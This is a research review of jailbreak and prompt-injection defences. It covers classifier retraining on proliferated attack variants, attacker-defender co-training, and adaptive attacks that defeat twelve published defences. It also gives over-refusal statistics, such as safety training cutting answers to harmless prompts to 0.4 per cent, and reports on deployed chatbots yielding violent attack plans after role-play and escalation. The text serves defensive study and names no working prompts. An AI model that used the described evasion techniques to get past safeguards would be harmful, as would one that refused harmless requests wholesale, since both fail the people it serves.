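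Refusals can rise sharply when the training data lacks harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a process on a Linux computer. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested an existing safety-training method called LLM-LAT on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The method stopped nearly all harmful replies, but the share of such harmless prompts that the model answered fell from 92.4 to 0.4 per cent.

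Retraining can also cause forgetting, where a model gets worse at tasks the new examples do not cover. When Liu and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 only to attack and defend, its score in a comparison with GPT-4o on ordinary instructions fell from 36.9 to 21.0 per cent. Mixing ordinary conversations into the training raised the score to 38.1 per cent but lost some of the gain in safety. A classifier retrained only on recent attacks could similarly get worse at catching older ones, so developers have reason to keep old examples in the training data.

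### Rapid Response: many variants from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, November 2024) made an early, clear case for this loop. Attackers had publicly broken even strong new defences within hours of their release. The paper proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block a whole class of them after seeing a few examples, instead of relying on a fixed defence.

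The central step is called jailbreak proliferation, in which a language model generates many variants of an observed jailbreak. Unlike automated red-teaming, which looks for new kinds of attack, proliferation produces more of a known kind. In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 70B imitated observed jailbreaks but changed the harmful goal, making 1,000 attempts for each attack strategy.

Peng and colleagues compared five ways to use these variants:

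- Regex: a language model writes text-matching patterns that catch the attacks, then refines them to avoid harmless prompts.
- Guard fine-tuning: developers continue training a safety classifier on the attacks, their variants and harmless prompts.
- Embedding: developers train a simple classifier on lists of numbers that represent each prompt's meaning.
- Guard few-shot: the safety classifier sees the five most similar known attacks alongside each new prompt, without any retraining.
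- Defence prompt: the system adds text to the user's prompt that is meant to neutralise an attack.

They tested these methods on six attack strategies, including one that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and one that puts the request into a cipher. Some test attacks were of the same kind as the observed examples, and others were altered, for instance by using a different cipher. They applied the defences to GPT-4o and two small open models, and used Llama Guard 2 as the classifier.

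Guard fine-tuning did best. Given one example of each attack strategy, it reduced the success rate of familiar attacks by 99.6 per cent and of altered ones by 93.6 per cent. An attack that had worked on half of the harmful goals would then work on about 0.2 per cent of them if it was familiar and 3 per cent if it was altered. Regex also cut the success of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold, but it lost much more of its effect on altered ones than guard fine-tuning did, probably because a pattern matches particular wording.

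The variants accounted for much of the benefit. When the classifier trained only on repeated copies of the observed examples, the attack success rate averaged 12 per cent across both kinds of test. With 1,000 attempts to generate variants of each strategy, it fell to about 1.3 per cent. The success rate was roughly 40 per cent lower when the strongest model wrote the variants than when the weakest did, although it did not fall with every increase in model capability.

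Guard fine-tuning also raised refusals of harmless prompts the least. But the harmless prompts used in both training and testing came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations that its compilers had filtered for inappropriate content. Peng and colleagues note that fitting the classifier to WildChat may explain part of the good result. The test also did not focus on harmless prompts that look harmful, which a retrained classifier is most likely to block.

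The altered attacks only partly show how the method would handle fluent jailbreaks. Some stayed in ordinary prose, but others added misspellings and random characters or encoded the text. The researchers also chose the alterations in advance, whereas a real attacker could run a new search against the retrained classifier. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the response system works may be able to design attacks that evade it.

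The method also depends on the developer detecting a harmful reply after the model has sent it, which may be too late if an attacker needs only one reply. Retraining helps more when misuse takes a long series of exchanges, or when people test a new jailbreak on minor requests before using it for dangerous ones.

Anthropic used a similar step for its 2025 classifiers, training them partly on attacks that a model wrote from descriptions of older attacks. Other researchers have applied the loop to the protected model instead of a separate classifier.

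### Training on a fuzzer's output

In *TURBOFUZZLLM*, Goel, Wu and colleagues (2025) at Amazon Web Services tested whether the jailbreaks a fuzzer finds could be used to make a model safer. They had modified GPTFuzzer to need about a third as many queries per jailbreak. One change removes a question from the search as soon as a template works on it, so the search moves on to harder questions.

The fuzzer's templates had produced 1,171 successful prompts against Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google. Goel and colleagues paired each prompt with a safe answer that Gemma itself had given to the same question, and fine-tuned the model on these pairs. They then ran a new search against it and also tried the old templates again:

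| Test | Original Gemma 7B | Fine-tuned Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| New search: questions jailbroken, out of 200 | 100% | 26% |
| New search: average queries per jailbroken question | 6.9 | 75.9 |
| Old templates: questions on which at least one worked, out of 100 | 100% | 35% |
| Old templates: questions on which the best one worked | 75% | 16% |

The new search is the more useful test, because the fuzzer could adapt to the retrained model. It still found 26 working templates, compared with 30 before, but needed nearly three times as many queries in total. Retraining also made the templates much less general, with each working on an average of two new questions instead of about seven.

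Both tests reused questions from the training data. In the second test, the model had also trained on successful prompts made from the same templates and questions, yet the old templates still worked on 35 of the 100 questions. Goel and colleagues did not measure how often the fine-tuned model refused harmless prompts. A model that refused everything would have got a perfect score on all four measures, so the results do not show how much the training reduced the model's usefulness.

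*Toward an Autonomous Purple Teaming Framework for Security and Safety* (Park, Kim and colleagues, December 2025) describes a more ambitious design, AutoPT, which would automate both the attacks and the retraining. It is part of a South Korean national research project. "Purple teaming" combines an attacking red team with a defending blue team. AutoPT's red module is a fuzzer that uses signals from inside the model to measure how far a prompt shifts the model from refusing towards complying. It passes a numerical description of each weakness to the blue module, which retrains the filters. The red module then attacks the updated system.

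Park and colleagues give evidence mainly for the attacking half of the loop. Their earlier fuzzer, which used this kind of signal, jailbroke open models on up to 95 per cent of goals with about half as many queries as LLM-Fuzzer. Their case study of the blue module covers a way to check whether anyone has tampered with a model. It doesn't retrain a filter on the fuzzer's discoveries, so it doesn't show that the complete loop works.

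### Google DeepMind's cycle for Gemini

Google DeepMind has used red-teaming results to train a commercial model, though to defend against indirect prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. Shi and colleagues describe a set of automated attacks that they run continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. They used the successful attacks to help train Gemini 2.5.

They first generated varied conversations in which an assistant uses tools such as email and has access to private information. They then used three search methods to find instructions that made the model leak this information, and a fourth method to generate thousands more instructions from the results. To get safe replies to train on, they added a warning to the prompt, ran the attacks again, and kept the replies in which the model ignored the injected instruction and did what the user had asked. A separate classifier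 removed replies that still seemed to follow the attacker's instructions.

To check for overfitting, the researchers kept some tools out of the training data. The email tool was in it, but the calendar tool was not. They then ran new searches against Gemini 2.5 and compared its attack success rates with those of Gemini 2.0:

| Attack | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
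|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average reduction was about 47 percentage points, but it varied greatly with the kind of text. Beam search, which uses random tokens, almost stopped working, while the two natural-language attacks remained much more effective. TAP still succeeded almost every time with the calendar tool, which was new to the model's safety training. The best TAP attack there took 2,160 queries, half as many as on Gemini 2.0, so retraining had not lengthened this search.

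Shi and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0, using five tools that were not in the training data. The success rate fell from 92 to 18 per cent. They write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had run only this test and not the new searches.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the fine-tuning, because Gemini 2.5 was also more capable. Shi and colleagues think its greater capability probably made it easier to attack in natural language, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. They report no noticeable loss of general ability. The model's score on a public leaderboard matched those of other top models, but that score does not directly measure whether the model has become too suspicious of legitimate emails.

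Retraining worked better when combined with another defence. When the researchers added a warning not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate with the calendar tool was 10.8 per cent on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2 per cent on Gemini 2.5. Most of the reduction came from the warning, which may be hard to use in a real product because users sometimes want an assistant to share private information with someone they trust.

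### Training the attacker and defender together

In each of these cycles, the attacks come from a fixed version of the model, so they are partly out of date once the model changes. Co-training uses reinforcement learning to update an attacker and a defender during the same run, rewarding each for succeeding against the other.

Liu and colleagues introduced Self-RedTeam in 2025. In this method, a single model rewrites a plain request as the attacker, then replies to the rewritten version as the defender. The two roles play a zero-sum game, so whatever one gains, the other loses.

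A short mathematical argument supports the method. It assumes that a judge gives each exchange a score between −1 and 1, which is negative if the reply is harmful and 0 if the defender refuses. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. If some prompt had a negative score at equilibrium, the attacker would use it. The defender could then raise the score to 0 by refusing, so the pair would not be an equilibrium. Every prompt must therefore have a score of at least 0 at equilibrium.

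This guarantee holds only at equilibrium, which real training may never reach, and a reply counts as safe only if the judge labels it safe. A model that refused every prompt would also score at least 0 on all of them. To discourage this, Self-RedTeam makes half of its training requests harmless and also lets the attacker win by getting the defender to refuse one of those.

Co-training through self-play made the attacks more varied. Against a fixed defender, the attacker used a single tactic for 86.3 per cent of its attacks and often changed the meaning of the original request. Under self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent. The self-play attacks also had a higher perplexity under the original model (24.7 compared with 8.6), which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of novelty. Both figures are low, so a perplexity filter would probably miss both kinds of attack.

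Self-play also made the defender more resistant to some unfamiliar attacks. On WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, the attack success rate against the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was 74.2 per cent originally, 50.5 per cent after training on a fixed set of attacks, and 37.2 per cent after self-play. On DAN prompts, however, self-play was no better than training on the fixed set. New searches with AutoDAN, the genetic algorithm, also still succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter model, although their success rate fell from 55.5 to 33.6 per cent.

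Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, disagree with two parts of this design. Their method, AdvGame, which came out of Meta in December 2025, uses separate models for the attacker and defender. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when asked cannot be a safe defender. Liu and colleagues prefer a single model partly because it takes less computation.

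Paulus and colleagues also reject the zero-sum game, because the attacker can win it by making the defender produce gibberish. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for making the defender treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful. The defender learns to respond to harmful requests with related safe information rather than just refusing.

The judge in AdvGame compares two replies instead of giving each one a score. The usual mathematical model for such comparisons is:

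P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

Here R is the unknown quality of a reply and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If R is 1 higher for reply A than for the other reply, the judge prefers A 73 per cent of the time. The method needs only the judge's choices, not the values of R, and Paulus and colleagues expect language models to compare replies more reliably than they score them.

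Tests on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 support this. The figures are attack success rates:

| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker does not learn to jailbreak | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each reply separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of recent model versions | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

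Letting the attacker improve helped, but less than the two other features. Separate scoring did worse even though the rewards looked better during training, which Paulus and colleagues interpret as the models exploiting weaknesses in the judge. Generating training examples with a running average of the model's recent versions also helped (last row), possibly because it keeps the model from overfitting to its latest changes.

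AdvGame is meant to defend against readable attacks. New searches with PAIR, which rewrites prompts in natural language, succeeded on 7.2 per cent of goals against the trained Qwen model, down from 45 per cent. GCG's gibberish suffixes still succeeded on 25.3 per cent, down from 61.6 per cent. Paulus and colleagues leave unreadable attacks to perplexity-based classifiers, citing the one Alon and Kamfonas built, but suffixes adapted to such a filter can evade it.

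### Why the three methods are hard to compare

Microsoft's AdvGRPO, which Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, presented in June 2026, trains two models in turn, switching every ten steps. The attacker makes several attempts at the same goal, and the method compares each reward r with the group's mean μ and standard deviation s:

advantage = (r − μ) / s

If four attempts receive rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the successful one has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58, so the attacker becomes more likely to repeat the success. If all four receive 0, the attacker learns nothing from them. A genetic algorithm has the same problem when every candidate fails. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore train the attacker alone first. When both models started untrained, the defender dominated because blocking weak attacks is easier than generating effective ones.

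All three teams tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 before and after training. The first three columns of results give attack success rates, and the last gives the share of harmless prompts from XSTest, a test of over-refusal, that the model answered:

| Method, as its own developers tested it | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 27.8 → 16.1% | 86.4 → 48.9% | 39.0 → 22.2% | 94.8 → 96.0% |
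| AdvGame | 31.6 → 4.7% | 69.6 → 8.5% | 36.3 → 10.3% | 82.4 → 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 18.8 → 8.1% | 85.9 → 31.7% | 39.3 → 25.7% | 95.6 → 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 18.8 → 4.7% | 85.9 → 21.2% | 39.3 → 24.0% | 95.6 → 93.6% |

Every row uses the same model, so the starting figures should match. They differ by up to 17 percentage points, probably because the judges differed and perhaps because the prompts did too. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that AdvGRPO answers more XSTest prompts than AdvGame, but they took AdvGame's figure from Meta's paper, where even the untrained model answered only 82.4 per cent. Relative to its own starting point, AdvGame lost 1.2 points, while AdvGRPO lost 2 with the larger attacker and none with the smaller.

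Liu and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam cut the success rate of DAN prompts from 39.0 to 22.2 per cent. But when Paulus and colleagues tested the model that Liu's team had released, they measured a rate of 36.3 per cent both before and after training.

AdvGame's lead on WildJailbreak also calls for caution, because AdvGame and Self-RedTeam trained on plain harmful requests from that collection, while AdvGRPO took its requests from AdvBench. DAN prompts are a better test of unfamiliar attacks. With Qwen, AdvGame did much better on them than the other methods, but with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 it reduced their success rate only from 49.3 to 42.0 per cent.

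The models refused more harmless prompts in some tests after training. After AdvGame training, the Llama model answered 69.9 per cent of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, down from 98.8 per cent, although it answered slightly more of XSTest's harmless prompts. Training against AdvGRPO's larger attacker made the Qwen defender safer than training against the smaller one, but it also led to more refusals. The share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts the defender answered fell from 99.2 per cent to 88.8 per cent with the larger attacker and to 95.6 per cent with the smaller one.

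Paulus and colleagues had also tried AdvGRPO's kind of reinforcement learning and found it unstable, but Bullwinkel and colleagues report stable training in every version they ran. The two findings may be compatible, because the teams used different judges and reward schemes, and Paulus and colleagues had said that better reward design might help. AdvGRPO remained stable without the attacker's initial training, but the average success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8 to 32.1 per cent. The size of that effect is uncertain, because each version was run only three times and results varied widely between runs.

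One version of AdvGRPO's attacker succeeded on about 90 per cent of goals against GPT-4.1 in conversations of up to five turns, but during training the attacks converged on a few ways of framing a request. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this may explain why the defender did poorly on DAN prompts. Two techniques for making the attacker's wording less predictable did not solve the problem, because the attacker could vary its words and keep the same strategy. The researchers suggest rewarding attacks that use new strategies and adding outside jailbreaks in many styles to the defender's training. Bounty reports and user traffic could supply some of these jailbreaks.

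## Whether defences keep pace with attackers who adapt

Retraining a classifier on past jailbreaks helps it block those and similar ones, but attackers can then design an adaptive attack to find prompts that the new version misses.

### Why fixed prompts make a weak test

If a school tests its chatbot's filter only on requests for plays that reveal the test answers, it won't learn whether the filter would stop a pupil who is refused a play and then asks for the answers in a song.

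Public collections of jailbreaks have the same weakness, because their prompts worked on some earlier model, usually one without the defence under test, and developers can read them and train on them. According to the *AI Security Leaderboard* report, FAR.AI's researchers rewrote public jailbreaks instead of copying them because developers patch the exact wording of widely circulated attacks.

A defence is only as good as its result against the best attack that someone could use on it. A test covers some of the possible attacks, so:

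highest success rate among the tested attacks ≤ highest success rate among all possible attacks

A single attack that works 90 per cent of the time shows that a defence has failed, but an untested attack may still work even if every tested one fails. Adaptive tests have the same limit, but they are designed to find the particular defence's weak point, so the success rates they measure usually come closer to the highest rate any attack could achieve.

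A test of a defence is adaptive only if the attack takes the defence into account, so running a standard optimiser is not enough. Boreiko and colleagues built a perplexity filter that stopped nearly all of GCG's prompts until the search took the filter into account. A researcher who ran only the first test would have concluded that the filter worked.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how well 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections withstood adaptive attacks. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each one, the team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Their options were gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, a genetic algorithm that used a language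 model for mutation, and an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% on each |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96 to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Over 90% on the first three, 71% on PIGuard |
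| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% on Data Sentinel, 76 to 95% on MELON |

(The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on a task that the attacker substituted for the user's. It was about as high as without the defence.)

Spotlighting marks trusted text with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material. With these defences in place, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference in the kinds of attack that worked with and without the added instructions.

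The three training methods used attacks collected or generated in advance. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2 per cent on fixed attacks, but the genetic algorithm reached 96 per cent. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image classifiers, where training gave real robustness only if it kept producing new attacks against the current version of the model. Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and AdvGRPO apply that idea to language models, but Nasr and colleagues did not test them.

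Three of the four filters are small language models trained to recognise malicious prompts, and the fourth, Model Armor, is a proprietary Google product. Many of the texts that passed them were not obviously harmful. A stricter filter would have flagged more of these texts but also many more harmless ones. Fluent jailbreaks cause the same problem for a perplexity threshold. Adding more filters did not solve this problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

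MELON depends on the attacker not knowing how it checks for injected instructions, but this secrecy gave it far too little protection. The genetic algorithm succeeded 95 per cent of the time with full knowledge of the defence, and 76 per cent with no information about it.

On a selected subset of the tests, the genetic algorithm succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison favoured the humans because hundreds of people had more chances than one program. Automated attackers have since improved. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that a model trained to attack other models substantially outperformed human red-teamers on a set of indirect prompt injections.

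Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks, so the study provides less evidence about jailbreaks than the number of defences suggests. The other results concern prompt injections, which can succeed by getting an assistant to take an action that looks routine, such as deleting a file. But a jailbreak that asks for weapons instructions has to produce text that an output classifier can recognise. None of the defences was a classifier like Anthropic's, which checks the reply as the model writes it, so the study does not show how well one would work.

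### What a real attacker can afford

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to test whether a defence could be broken, not how much work that would take. They argue that a defence should not count as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can defeat it in a day. This is a sensible standard for calling a defence secure, but a provider may also want to know how many attackers a defence will stop, which depends on how much work an attack takes.

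The automated attacks on the filters received each filter's verdict and confidence score. Someone using a hosted chatbot may see only a refusal. Without the score, an attacker cannot distinguish near misses from clear failures, so the search is slower but still possible. The UK AI Security Institute has developed an adaptive attack, boundary point jailbreaking, that needs only black-box access.

A provider can also ban accounts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability q. The chance of a success before the account is lost is:

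p / [p + (1 − p)q]

If p is 1 per cent and q is 5 per cent, this comes to about 17 per cent, so an attacker would need six accounts on average. If better safeguards cut p to 0.1 per cent, the attacker would need about 51. If the provider also took a $50 deposit for each account and kept it after a ban, those safeguards would raise the attacker's average cost in deposits from about $300 to $2,550. Without a deposit, new accounts might cost almost nothing, and the bans would then achieve little.

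In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview about FAR.AI's tests, Gleave similarly argues that account bans are currently weak because resellers make them easy to evade. He says Anthropic has blocked accounts from China, yet everyone he knows there has an account. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit, which would make replacing banned accounts expensive without making users prove their identity.

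Gleave worked on attacks of this kind for a decade and mostly believed defenders could not win, but he now thinks defence has the advantage when an attacker wants detailed help over many exchanges. Fooling an image classifier takes one imperceptible change to a picture, whereas a jailbroken chatbot has to understand the harmful request and keep working on it for thousands of tokens without triggering a monitor. Gleave has found it hard to stop models from discussing the harmful task in their reasoning, which a provider can monitor even when the final answer is in code.

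He is less optimistic about subjects where harmful and legitimate requests look alike, such as cybersecurity. Writing a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's presence on a computer, is similar to writing an ordinary operating system driver. A provider can tolerate blocking many harmless biology questions, but blocking a similar share of programming requests would make a coding assistant far less useful.

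Jailbreaks seem to have become harder to find. According to the show notes for Gleave's interview, a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about two years of testing with most of the leading developers, Davies reports that his team broke every system it tested but that the attacks had become much harder to find. Both findings can be true because a defence may stop most attackers even if it never stops the best ones.

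### Keeping pace as a share of time

Defences could be said to keep pace if each new jailbreak stays usable only briefly. Suppose a new family of attacks appears every 20 days, and the developer takes 5 days to detect it and deploy a fix. The system is then exposed for a quarter of the time:

share of time exposed = (detection time + repair time) / interval between new families

New families would not really appear on a schedule. If they appear at random, several may be open at once, and at other times there may be none. The average number open is the same ratio, r, and the share of time with at least one open is 1 − exp(−r). These invented cases show how the share changes:

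| Average interval between new families | Time to detect and fix | Average number open | Time with at least one open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 1 day | 0.05 | 5% |
| 20 days | 5 days | 0.25 | 22% |
| 20 days | 20 days | 1 | 63% |
| 5 days | 5 days | 1 | 63% |
| 5 days | 20 days | 4 | 98% |

A developer's position depends only on the ratio of its response speed to its attackers' productivity, so if attackers become four times as productive, the developer has to respond four times as fast to keep it the same.

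The interval between new families of jailbreaks depends partly on how hard they are to find and how many people are looking. If ten experts each needed four weeks to find a jailbreak, and no two found the same one, a new jailbreak would appear about every three days. Automated search shortens the interval if it finds new kinds of attack, but not if it only produces variants that existing defences already block. New products can shorten it too. Gleave points out that longer context windows, which let a model read more text at once, make it exponentially harder to cover the possible attacks in training.

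Detection takes longest when attackers keep a jailbreak to themselves. The notes to the Cognitive Revolution interview compare jailbreaks to zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers can exploit before the maker knows about them. A fluent jailbreak is also harder to notice in user traffic than gibberish. If a developer finds a family of jailbreaks through its own red-teaming and fixes it before anyone else discovers it, attackers never get to use it.

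Outside researchers can speed up detection, but only if someone reads their reports. Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper describe a universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported in October 2025 to SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, receiving only an automated response. The bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports about weapons-related jailbreaks, but they require confidentiality agreements that may prevent a researcher from warning other developers whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 requires no such agreement and explicitly allows researchers to warn other companies.

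Developers can fix a jailbreak faster by retraining a classifier on many variants of one example, but checking the new version for false positives and resolving disputes over severity take time. Gleave says one developer gave a jailbreak its highest priority, while another replied that a similar finding was "not on our roadmap". The Frontier Model Forum intends its rating scale to give teams developing patches a common standard, according to Tom's Hardware.

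Fixes can also fail. If one in five failed and the developer had to repeat the whole process, the average time to close a family would rise from 5 days to 6.25, and the exposure in the first example would rise from 25 to 31 per cent. A fix can also be partial. Goel and colleagues trained a model against a set of templates, but some of the templates kept working.

Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate how exposed a real system is. Developers do not regularly report how often people find new jailbreak families or how long each goes unfixed, and outsiders can't know how many remain secret. Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose an independent clearing house that would publish, for each model, how frequent and severe jailbreaks are and how long they take to fix.

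The security company F5 reports that the United States lifted its export controls on Claude Fable 5 after 18 days and that the suspended model returned with a new classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also flagged some legitimate programming requests. The 18 days are a poor estimate of repair time because they include the time the government took to decide. The tests also covered only the known technique, not new attacks designed to get past the classifier.

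Even a low exposure offers little protection against an attacker who needs only one answer. The calculation also weights every jailbreak family equally, so a developer would need to count severe jailbreaks separately from those that give attackers little of value.

### What tests of deployed models have found

FAR.AI's July 2026 tests produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were combinations drawn from 67 techniques. Of these, 23 were ways of framing the harmful request, and the rest added supporting text, changed the format or sent a follow-up message. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per risk domain. They dropped it for any domain where it worked on fewer than half of the requests, and tested the remaining combinations on progressively larger sets.

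The totals for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. When people checked a sample of the automatic judge's decisions, it had missed 23.6 per cent of the real jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that actually worked on 90 per cent of requests would score about 69 per cent on average, below FAR.AI's threshold of 75 per cent. The judge's misses are less likely to explain the zeros for Claude and GPT. After a second review, people found no real jailbreaks among 200 randomly chosen replies from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

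Newer models were not always safer. FAR.AI's expert-guided attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. Random search also found no universal biology jailbreak for Gemini. Gleave attributes the difference between domains partly to developers starting with biology, and estimates that safeguards take about a year of work to get ready for use. This suggests that developers can catch up with known techniques where they make the effort, but that progress in one subject does not automatically carry over to others.

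MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, compared a larger group of 39 models. Its AILuminate Jailbreak benchmark measures the resilience gap, which is the difference between a model's safety scores with and without jailbreaks. Every model scored lower under attack. This shows that the problem is widespread, but not how much each model's score fell.

More recent figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests safeguards against chemical and biological misuse on 54 models. It reports a 1.4 per cent chance that a single attempt will break the chemical safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and a 5.7 per cent chance for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Both reports date from November 2026. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on the first model and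 12 on the second. Real attempts are not independent, but iAfrica reports that the tracker found these safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

OpenAI says in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *GPT-Red*, the company's automated attacker succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and it trained the attacker partly to improve its models' defences, so an outside attacker's results might differ.

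### Why a clean result on static attacks is not proof

FAR.AI's attacks were static, meaning that their wording, including that of any follow-up messages, did not depend on the model's replies. The researchers left out every method that repeatedly revises a prompt in response to the target, including GCG, because running them for so many attacks and requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks "tend to plateau".

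Even after 1,000 random failures, up to about 0.3 per cent of all combinations could still be universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The 67 techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3 per cent would be more than 300,000. The true number may be zero, and the 500 expert-guided attacks also produced none. But if any exist, an adaptive attacker could use partial successes to guide the search instead of relying on chance. Gleave mentions a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows that the model was not secure despite its clean result in this test.

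*aiXamine* (2026) shows how much a ranking can depend on whether the attack responds to the model. It scored models from 0 to 100, with higher scores for greater robustness, on two sets of fixed attacks and on PAIR, which rewrites its prompt after each failure:

| Model | Known jailbreaks | Ciphers | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 97.1 | 38 |
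| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99 |

On the known jailbreaks, the five models score within five points of each other, and Grok 4.1 does slightly better than GPT-5. Under PAIR, the scores range from 20 to 99.

A determined attacker could still succeed against Qwen3.5-27B despite its score of 99. PAIR adapts to a model's replies, but its general method has been public since 2023 and developers can train against it. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues warn against treating any standard attack as a target. An attacker can also download and retrain Qwen3.5-27B because it is an open-weight model. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model.

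Automated attackers are beginning to change their methods as well as their prompts. *RedDarwin*, published in October 2026, applies evolutionary search to whole attack procedures and tests the resulting attacks on frontier models.

Human attackers can adapt without special software. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* describes a covert test in which investigators from the United States Government Accountability Office tried to get plans for violent attacks from the consumer versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok available in spring 2026. All four refused at first, but each produced a plan in under 12 hours once the investigators tried known techniques such as role-play, disguised requests and gradual escalation.

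This is compatible with FAR.AI's finding that its attacks produced no universal jailbreaks for the leading Claude and GPT models. The investigators tested different versions, needed only one plan from each chatbot, and could change their approach after every refusal.
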